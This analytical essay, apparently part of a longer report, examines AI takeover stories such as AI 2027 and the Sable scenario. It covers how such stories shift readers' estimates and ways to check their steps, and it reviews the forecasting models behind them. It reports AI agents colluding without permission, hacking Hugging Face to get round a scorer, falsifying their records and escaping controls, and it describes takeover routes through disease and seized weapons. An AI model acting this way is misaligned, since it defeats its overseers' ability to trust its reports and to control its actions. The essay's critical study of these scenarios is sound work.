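Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits Field's suspicion that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, though newcomers may simply have had less settled opinions. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even though the poll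 was anonymous.

The best evidence on how much of such a change in readers' views to believe comes from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, by the research group AI Impacts. It describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, 65 per cent gave the same answer twice, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

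One of the eleven arguments was a fake. It had the same introduction as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only described how AI might contribute to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was also the third worst at raising their estimates, so readers weren't completely insensitive to content. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact rankings mean little, but overall the fake's results looked much like those of the real arguments. Part of any change between two surveys is therefore probably noise, and neither Georgiadis nor Kestin and Soares could measure how much.

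In the first of the four polls, each argument was followed by a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose on average. The lists were not assigned at random, so some other difference between the polls may explain the change. The reversal is still striking, and takeover stories rarely come with counterarguments. A story's effect may depend a good deal on whether the reader also sees criticism of it at around the same time.

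People gave lower probabilities when they answered by choosing from buttons, perhaps because one button was for less than 1 per cent. The argument least effective at raising estimates cited experts who gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5 per cent as the example. A reader of the post suggested that this figure anchored people's estimates, which averaged 24 per cent, and pulled them down.

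Effects this small are hard to study. Suppose a story raises people's estimates by 1.3 points more than an argument does, and the changes in their estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### The year in the title

Although nobody has measured how *AI 2027* changed its readers' estimates, there is a good record of one thing they misunderstood. Many treated the year in the title as a firm prediction. It was only the authors' mode, or most likely year, and not their median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can differ by years when a forecast has a long tail, as in this invented example:

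| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is in 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs can call 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 25 per cent chance.

Forecasts of AI progress tend to have this shape because many things could delay it and few could speed it up as much. In a blog post about reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project gave the examples of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. None is likely enough to be included in a story of the most likely events. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

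When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists newspapers and magazines that misreported these forecasts. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. That comparison would make the forecaster in the table appear to have moved the date back two years even if their beliefs had stayed the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland had in fact moved their dates back somewhat by then. The business magazine Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the story people die in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

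The authors were partly responsible for readers' focus on the date. They published a clarifying note in November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario, and they admit that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the name was one reason readers focused on the date more than the team had expected. The year in the name had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they finished.

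It is less clear that a near date frightens people. In a March 2024 experiment reported by UC Merced, researchers told some Americans that AI would threaten their jobs by 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. People given the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. They might react differently to a takeover, but the title "AI 2027" more obviously harms its authors' credibility. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a sceptical engineer accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that the group had always given probabilities spread over several years. The engineer answered that plenty of other people had also taken 2027 as a confident prediction.

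### One future instead of a distribution

The case for stories as communication is that hardly anyone can take in a full probability distribution over futures, which would have to cover when AI can automate research, what goals it acquires, how governments react, and how these affect each other. Most people can follow a description of one future drawn from that distribution. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. He also thinks that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* may have a clearer picture of the threat than those who came another way, though this is an author's impression of his own readers.

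A single future can't show how widely the possibilities vary. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings to their scenario partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. Rival scenarios by other people would also have helped, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

Lifland notes that a scenario built from the most likely event at each point will contain too few surprises. If there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary, a writer using this method would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. Drawing events at random would give a more typical future, but critics would then pick out the extraordinary event as far-fetched, and that particular event would indeed be very unlikely. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few extraordinary events.

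Some critics object that detailed takeover stories persuade people without giving them evidence. Another writer could take the same facts to a different ending, and readers can't tell from the story alone which ending the facts support. *AI 2027* links to long research supplements, but there is no record of how many readers opened them. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility of the message are key to raising people's sense of risk. A good writer can frighten readers without new evidence, and footnotes can make a story look credible to people who never follow them.

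Abstract arguments have a similar problem. In the AI Impacts polls, people rated every argument, including the one about music, between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average for how compelling it was. Takeover may also be the wrong subject for getting people to act, whether it is presented as a story or an argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the best.

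### Who read AI 2027

In the first few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, almost a million people visited its website, and 166,000 watched Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland had put the chance of so much attention at only about one in ten. The document is very long, so many visitors presumably didn't finish it, and nobody surveyed them on their beliefs before and after their visit.

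Kokotajlo has written on the AI Futures Project's blog that reaching powerful people is perhaps the group's third priority, after getting the ideas right and explaining them engagingly to a wide audience. Its work still reached the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers have mostly taken the story as a warning about competition with China rather than unsafe AI. A reader who mainly remembers the Chinese spies could conclude that America should keep racing, which is what the story's committee decides in the ending where nearly everyone dies.

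## Checking whether the steps are technically possible

Takeover stories make claims about computers, factories, diseases and armies, and people who know those subjects can check many of these claims. Finding a false claim can rule out one route to takeover. If a claim is correct, the step it describes could happen, but this is weak evidence that it will.

### Splitting a story into claims

A checker can start by rewriting the story as a list of claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. "The AI escapes and takes over the power grid" contains at least four: the AI can get out of its developer's computers, it can find other computers to run on, it can break into the systems that control the grid, and the grid's engineers can't regain control of those systems. The last claim is easy to miss because the sentence doesn't mention engineers.

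The right evidence depends on what the claim is about:

- For AI capability, such as breaking into a network, the best evidence is tests of existing systems and reports of real incidents.
- For resources and time, such as how soon robots could replace a workforce, it is production records and the judgment of people who have built similar things.
- For physical processes, such as how a disease spreads or how much a gas warms the planet, established science often has an answer already.
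- For human responses, such as whether a government would shut down a dangerous system, there is history, and there are exercises in which officials act out the decision.

Claims about resources and time often need some arithmetic before an expert can check them. In *AI 2027*, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If they had been making 10,000 a month at the start of that year, output would have to grow a hundredfold in twelve months, doubling about every eight weeks. If they had started at 100,000 a month, it would have to double only about every 16 weeks. An industrial engineer can judge whether either rate is feasible without taking a position on superintelligence.

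The checker should mark claims for which there is no evidence yet. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) similarly argues in *We're all going to die?* that a percentage given for an existential threat can express only personal confidence, because there are no past cases from which to work out the odds.

Finally, the claims must be compatible with each other. An AI might be able to prepare an attack in secret, or to attack everywhere at once, but doing both is harder because preparing to attack everywhere involves many people, places and shipments, any of which could reveal the plan. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, makes this objection to the race ending of *AI 2027*. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, complains that such stories spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone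 is killed. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly calls much of the discussion there superficial about practical matters.

### The Sable story, claim by claim

The table applies this procedure to the main steps of the Sable story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Claim | About | Who or what could check it | Evidence by December 2026 |
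|---|---|---|---|
| Sable reasons in a form its makers can't read | AI capability | Designs of leading models | The agents that attacked Hugging Face still reasoned in readable text |
| It protects its goals from retraining | AI capability | Experiments on models during training | The summer's incidents don't settle it |
| Its copies act together without permission | AI capability | Incident reports | Agents did this in July 2026 |
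| They break into outside computers and stay there | AI capability | Incident reports, security tests | Good for breaking in, poor for staying |
| They recruit people who don't know who they work for | Human response | Incident reports, fraud investigators | Agents have manipulated people, on a small scale |
| An engineered disease kills many and leaves more in need of treatment | Physical process | Biologists, working in private | Natural epidemics do this; whether an AI could cause one is a separate claim |
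| Survivors let AI and robots take over the work | Human response | Historians, economists | Only loose historical comparisons |
| Robots keep power stations and chip factories running without people | Resources and time | Engineers | Robots can't do this today, and people dispute how soon they could |
| Sable makes itself far smarter and keeps its goals | AI capability | Nothing yet | None |

The evidence is much better for the early steps than the late ones, so it matters which late steps the ending needs. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical review, rapid self-improvement isn't essential to the book's argument, and the story deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until late on. Sable has already won by the time it becomes far smarter. But it does need the robots, because without them it still depends on people to keep its computers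 running, and those people could eventually turn it off. A sceptic who can investigate only one claim should probably choose the one about robots.

A second version of a story can also show what the plot depends on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video changed the book's story. The video simplifies some events to fit the time and changes others to bring Sable closer to current AI. Its makers note that the book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models lacked but might plausibly have within a few years, including reasoning in raw numbers. If Sable thinks in English instead, the story doesn't need that ability, but the writer has to explain why nobody at Galvanic read its reasoning.

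### Asking specialists

The RAND study that Vermeer described in Scientific American is the clearest example of specialists checking the physical side of a takeover story. How much it would take to kill everyone is a question about a physical process, but what an AI would have to do to bring that about depends mostly on resources, time and how people respond. Industrial greenhouse gases, for instance, could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would still need factories to make them, and people would have to fail to notice or stop the work.

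ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the study found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. It also reports Vermeer's view that extinction by AI is not impossible but highly unlikely. The study can't really support the "highly unlikely" part, because it estimated no probabilities. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work wargames and simulations, which makes it sound more like an experiment than it was. Vermeer's own account describes calculation and argument.

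A takeover doesn't require extinction, so most of the published stories don't depend on RAND's hardest requirement, reaching every isolated community. But Sable and the AI in Clymer's story do have to keep operating without human support, which the RAND study treats as a serious obstacle.

Political scientists have done less. Gunitsky has seen almost no one in international relations ask how a threat to the whole species would change the structure of world politics. As a result, few of the people best qualified to judge whether great powers would make peace, as America and China do in *AI 2027*, have looked at the question.

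### Could AI defeat an army?

In his October 2026 essay, Steckler draws on his experience commanding a military company to assess one step in the story, the seizure of power by force. He doubts that AI could do it. He takes that summer's escapes and break-ins seriously, and grants that some people foresaw how early losses of control might go. But he thinks this tempts readers to believe the rest of the story, in which AI goes from hacking to overthrowing governments.

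In his account, three things would have to be true. The AI would have to want power, it would have to be physically capable of defeating or deterring armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it get that far. He then lists the ways it might do it:

1. It takes over weapons that armies already have, most often drones and other systems that the army itself has handed over to AI.
2. It builds its own weapons, in factories that it has built, seized or persuaded people to run.
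3. It gets armies not to fight, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dares to resist.

Most of his detailed evidence concerns the first. The American armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Their equipment is generally locked up, operated by people and not connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million in attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they completely controlled the internet and the power grid. Pilots fly most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, the AI in them is narrow, and crews still have to switch the drones on or load them onto catapults.

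An army could replace all this with equipment that AI can control, but Steckler expects that to take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He argues that the world would become more alert to the danger during any such delay.

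He is responding to a view he considers common in AI safety, and quotes Cotra's swarm story as an example. In her story, by the time the agents control an AI company, governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems". He also says Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman have set out their own versions, and cites a LessWrong post titled "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over" as a summary of the field.

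Cotra could accept nearly everything he says about today's equipment, because her story begins after armies have come to depend on AI. They disagree about how fast that could happen. His best examples come from peacetime or its immediate aftermath, when being slow does an army little harm, whereas *AI 2027* assumes an arms race. The horses are also an awkward example for him, because the army that still had mounted units early in the 1940s had tens of thousands of tanks a few years later. But those tanks took enormous factories and years of visible effort to build, and each one still needed a crew.

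Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply, but older writing suggests what one might say. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that the AI it describes could win a literal war against the whole world's combined forces if it had that goal, and that anyone who believes this should be worried even before settling why an AI would attack. *Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, suggests a different reply, that AI may not need to defeat anyone. Its example is the supposed "takeover" of critical infrastructure. It tells readers to start from the world as it is and play events forward, "injecting no convenient miracles on behalf of humanity". That is a good rule for checking any of these claims, provided it also rules out convenient miracles on behalf of the AI.

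The reply that best fits the published plots is that most of them don't contain a battle. Sable, Clymer's AI and the AI at the end of *AI 2027* all use disease. A locked helicopter doesn't protect its crew from infection, although the helicopter and some of the crew may survive, and the AI then has to deal with them. Steckler's third route allows for a threat of this kind, but his military evidence doesn't show that the threat would fail.

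He also argues that no single obstacle is insurmountable but that their combination makes takeover improbable. This is valid only if the obstacles are fairly independent. The same condition applied to Silver's six stages for Trump. A war might lead an army to simultaneously buy autonomous weapons, build factories for them quickly and worry less about safety. If so, a sceptic can't count the unlikelihood of each as a separate reason to doubt that a takeover will happen.

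A reader who rejects his conclusion may still accept his practical advice. He wants safety advocates to focus on the nearer danger of poorly controlled AI in military systems, because many of the remedies are the same and because national security officials are likely to dismiss a dramatic takeover story.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tests the early steps of several stories. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

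*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, reconstructs what followed. The agents looking for a way to cheat were mostly stuck on impossible tasks. They noticed traces of one another in a service they all used, and one set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

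Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the exercises. But they believed the scoring system would also read a record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they spent days looking for a way round this check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check of their work, so their original cheat would have been enough.

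The investigation supports some steps that readers might have thought far-fetched in 2025. The agents organised themselves without permission. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents divided the work further. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

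The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. They had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they said it was to fool the automated scorer. This is much closer to the opening story, in which a company rewards high test scores and gets an AI that pursues them, than to Sable, which deceives its makers so that it can keep its goals.

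The agents were also less united than the copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. They included several models, some agents pressured others into sacrificing their runs, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Together they still did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even over a long run, so a takeover story may not need perfectly loyal copies.

The incident provides hardly any evidence about lasting control. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The agents did not run a company, support themselves financially, use physical force or survive a determined attempt to remove them. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not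 study that period.

The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, which is what a reader of takeover stories would most like to know. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Two of the three investigators, Cotra and Greenblatt, had already published takeover scenarios of the kind Steckler criticises, which might affect what they emphasise but is unlikely to affect the number of messages they reported.

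### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests show how reliably a model can do something that an incident has shown to be possible. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests by having models attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported at the time that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

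Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

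Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on that network. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a run (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). That rate doesn't apply to real companies, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test supports the claim that an AI can get into a well-designed network, but it doesn't show that an AI could stay there for months while people hunted for it, as Sable's copies must.

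An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same range, yet its agents took part in the July incident. It was not the main model involved, and the agents at Hugging Face had found working login details exposed on the internet. Still, a model that fails a hard test alone may do real damage when it works alongside other agents or attacks a partly unsecured target. A checker who relied only on tests of single agents could therefore wrongly conclude that a story's break-in was impossible.

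### The authors' review after one year

Yudkowsky and colleagues published their review of the year on 16 September 2026, exactly a year after the book came out. It describes agents that could do hours of software work in 2025, a model with the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026, and agents that escaped inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet. In July, agents hacked other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. The review also repeats Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that started, died out and started again over the summer, and that chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

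Several of these events resemble the middle of the Sable story, in which copies act together, escape and make use of people. The credit the book deserves for this depends on what a sceptic would have expected. Suppose a reader gives the book's view of AI a 10 per cent chance of being right, and gives a 90 per cent chance to a rival view that AI is troublesome but controllable. If a break-in by 2026 was 60 per cent likely under the book's view and 30 per cent likely under the rival view, the event should raise the reader's confidence in the book's view from 10 to about 18 per cent. If it was 50 per cent likely under the rival view, that confidence should rise only to about 12 per cent.

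These numbers are invented, and nobody recorded real estimates beforehand. Steckler accepts the summer's events but rejects the ending, so for him the events hardly favour either view. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that Sable's path was only an example, so a mismatch counts less against them, but a match also supports them less than if they had committed to that path. Before comparing a story with the news, a checker should list the steps that are due, define what would count as evidence that each has happened, and ask someone who rejects the ending how likely each step is.

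### When the AI is smarter than the author

A list of this kind can't include moves its author can't think of. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained this difficulty by comparing it to facing a far better chess player. The comparison also gives a reason for confidence about the outcome, since a weak player facing a grandmaster can safely predict who will win without knowing how the game will go.

Chess ratings let us calculate a player's expected score without predicting any moves. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. But the formula works because the ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules, with equal pieces on both sides. If the stronger player starts without a queen and two rooks, the rating gap alone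 is no longer enough to predict who will win.

Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess because moving material around the planet and building machines take time, however clever the planner. People also start with a large material advantage, since they control the power stations, factories and weapons. Greater intelligence might make up for this, since a smarter agent could need fewer experiments, waste less material, or persuade people to do things it can't do itself. But there are no past conflicts of this kind from which to estimate how much intelligence would offset a given material advantage.

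The chess argument can also make a story impossible to refute. If a critic shows that one plan fails, the author can answer that a smarter agent would have found another. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes a related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments and illustrates them with parables, including the whole Sable story.

The Sable story has a partial defence, because Sable wins before it becomes vastly smarter than people. A critic can therefore examine the break-ins, the recruits and the disease as the work of something not far beyond human ability. If even one plan a human author can write would work, a smarter agent could do at least as well by following it. This argument doesn't need the comparison with chess. If every written plan fails, that doesn't show that a smarter agent would fail too, but the claim that "it would think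 of something" is a forecast about an opponent nobody has met, and the checker should record it as a forecast.

An author can make such a step refutable without describing the AI's moves by stating the limits it works within. For the replacement of human workers, these might be five years, a given number of robots at the start, and no more than a few thousand people who know what is happening. Engineers could then show that no plan would fit within those limits. If the author responds by allowing ten years, the revised story also gives other people five more years to notice.

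## How AI 2027's numbers were built, criticised and scored

Few takeover stories contain dates and quantities that a critic can check. *AI 2027* contains many, and its plot depends most on the date when the fictional company OpenBrain gets an AI that can do all of its programming, March 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, published a computer model alongside the story to show that such a date was plausible. Critics found real faults in the model, some of which Lifland's team corrected before later replacing it. The team has also been scoring the story's predictions against actual events.

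### From METR's tests to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and cheaper. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The AI has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to decide which ones are worth doing.

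The forecast relies on METR's measurements of time horizons. METR gives software tasks to AI systems and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent chance that the right figure was between 2.5 and 9 months.

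They also had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. These estimates are much closer in calendar time because the horizon grows by repeated doubling. With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, and going to a month and a half takes 10. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, reaching Lifland's horizon would take about six years and reaching Jurkovic's a little under four. Their simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release, and shortened the wait because better AI would speed up AI research.

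Lifland put more trust in a more complicated model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people work on for up to eight hours. It then adds the time to close seven gaps between those tidy tasks and real work at an AI company. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to manage projects that take a person about a month, 6 months for it to work without automatic feedback, and 3 months for it to cope with very large codebases. His seven estimates add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress.

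With Lifland's numbers, the time-horizon model gave a median of August 2027 and the gaps model gave December 2028. His own forecast, which allowed for factors the models left out, was 2030. Three professional forecasters the team consulted forecast 2033.

In the story, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within the year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the April model, describes the stages in between. Once AI does all the coding, a company can run experiments faster, but it still needs people with "research taste", the ability to pick good experiments and learn from the results. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. After that, progress may accelerate or fizzle out, depending on whether the AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In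 April 2025 Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with an 80 per cent range from 2.5 to 40 times.

### How shrinking doublings reach infinity

Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, to what they called a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. One argument for it is that a person who can handle a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-hour project to a two-hour one may require more.

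If the first doubling takes t months, then n doublings take

t × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10t × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first one. The first doubling takes t = 4.5 months, so the whole series takes 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, leaving out any help that AI gives to research.

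| Months after March 2025 | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the two curves differ by less than the uncertainty in any single measurement, so the early data could hardly show which was right. Two years later, AI can do a week and a half of work on one curve and five years of work on the other.

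The date of infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which later doublings shrink. It would be April 2027 if the first doubling took 2.5 months and September 2032 if it took 9, though Lifland and Jurkovic considered both lengths fairly plausible. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the wait is 45 months if each later doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, 30 months if each is 15 per cent shorter, and 56 months if each is 8 per cent shorter.

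### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland's team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, then replied to the critique that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's most striking objection was that the starting horizon has no effect on the date of infinity. If the best AI of March 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the curve would still become infinite in December 2028. Lifland's team replied that nobody should change the starting horizon and leave the doubling time alone, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings further back on the same curve. Its next doubling would take roughly 16 years, and infinity would be more than 160 years away. This is a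 good answer to the puzzle, but it commits the team to a curve that should also fit the past, when doublings should have been slower.

titotal tested that by running the model backwards, and it fitted the past badly. Most of the trouble came from a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that this would rise to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, Lifland had intended the figure to be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Correcting the bug moved the median date back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, which the team put down largely to luck because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

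titotal also thought the team had given too little reason for choosing this curve. Lifland's team agreed that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but by December they believed superexponential growth deserved more than 45 per cent. Their main argument, which METR had also made, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must go vertical before then. The argument gives no reason to expect the acceleration to begin in 2025, or for each doubling to be exactly 10 per cent shorter. When Lifland compared the difficulty of tasks lasting hours, weeks and years, his intuitions implied about 7 per cent for shorter tasks and 30 per cent for longer ones. He didn't consider this strong evidence, and the new model uses 8 per cent as its median.

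The April model also treated the 15 minutes and the 10 per cent as exact. In May 2025 Lifland added a range for the shrinkage, which moved the median by only about a month. In response to another critic, Peter Johnson, he also allowed for diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months. All the corrections together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

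Another complaint was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed the time horizons of past AI models and a curve climbing from them to the superhuman coder. Lifland's team admitted, after titotal discovered it, that the curve had not come from their forecasting model. They then found that they had also drawn it wrongly. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15 per cent less time than the last, but their code applied the reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Kokotajlo and Alexander had meanwhile posted new AI results next to versions of the curve as modest evidence for the forecast. The team pointed out that the actual model had predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked even better beside the right curve.

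titotal and Lifland also disagree about what such models are for. titotal thinks nobody should make life decisions on the basis of a model without strong theory or a good fit to data. Lifland answers that people can't avoid the question, since someone who starts law school is implicitly betting that AI won't make the degree worthless. He argues that a rough model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The corrections give each of them some support. The median moved by 27 months when people checked the code, so it is a poor reason to prefer 2027 to 2029. But even the corrected model gave a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which is too high for a law student to ignore.

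### How much the story depended on the model

The story's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027, did not come from the model. The model's medians were all later, though 2027 was among its most likely years. Lifland's team already had the date when they chose the curve on the website, and they picked one that reached a superhuman coder around then. Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on tabletop exercises, expert feedback and his experience at OpenAI.

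The model also doesn't cover the steps that make *AI 2027* a takeover story, such as Agent-4 becoming disloyal or a committee voting a particular way. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2029, nearly all of the plot could still happen later. But the delay would give governments and safety researchers more time, and the race ending depends on people having very little time.

The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model had. The team attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence. Since revising one component could move the forecast by years, the April model was a poor foundation for a month-by-month story.

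Another elaborate forecast, which Cotra made in 2020, had the same weakness. It put human-level AI around 2050. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's retrospective on it. The forecast was close on spending and the price of computing power, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent. Alexander credited an earlier critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, with seeing that such a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and that many of Cotra's numbers were rough guesses.

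### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They scored each measure by its pace relative to the story, so one that moved half as fast as predicted scored 50 per cent. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent in February 2026 and raised it to about 75 per cent in a note added in July. At 65 per cent, the 21 months from the story's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. The story's year of rapid progress, which ends in superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

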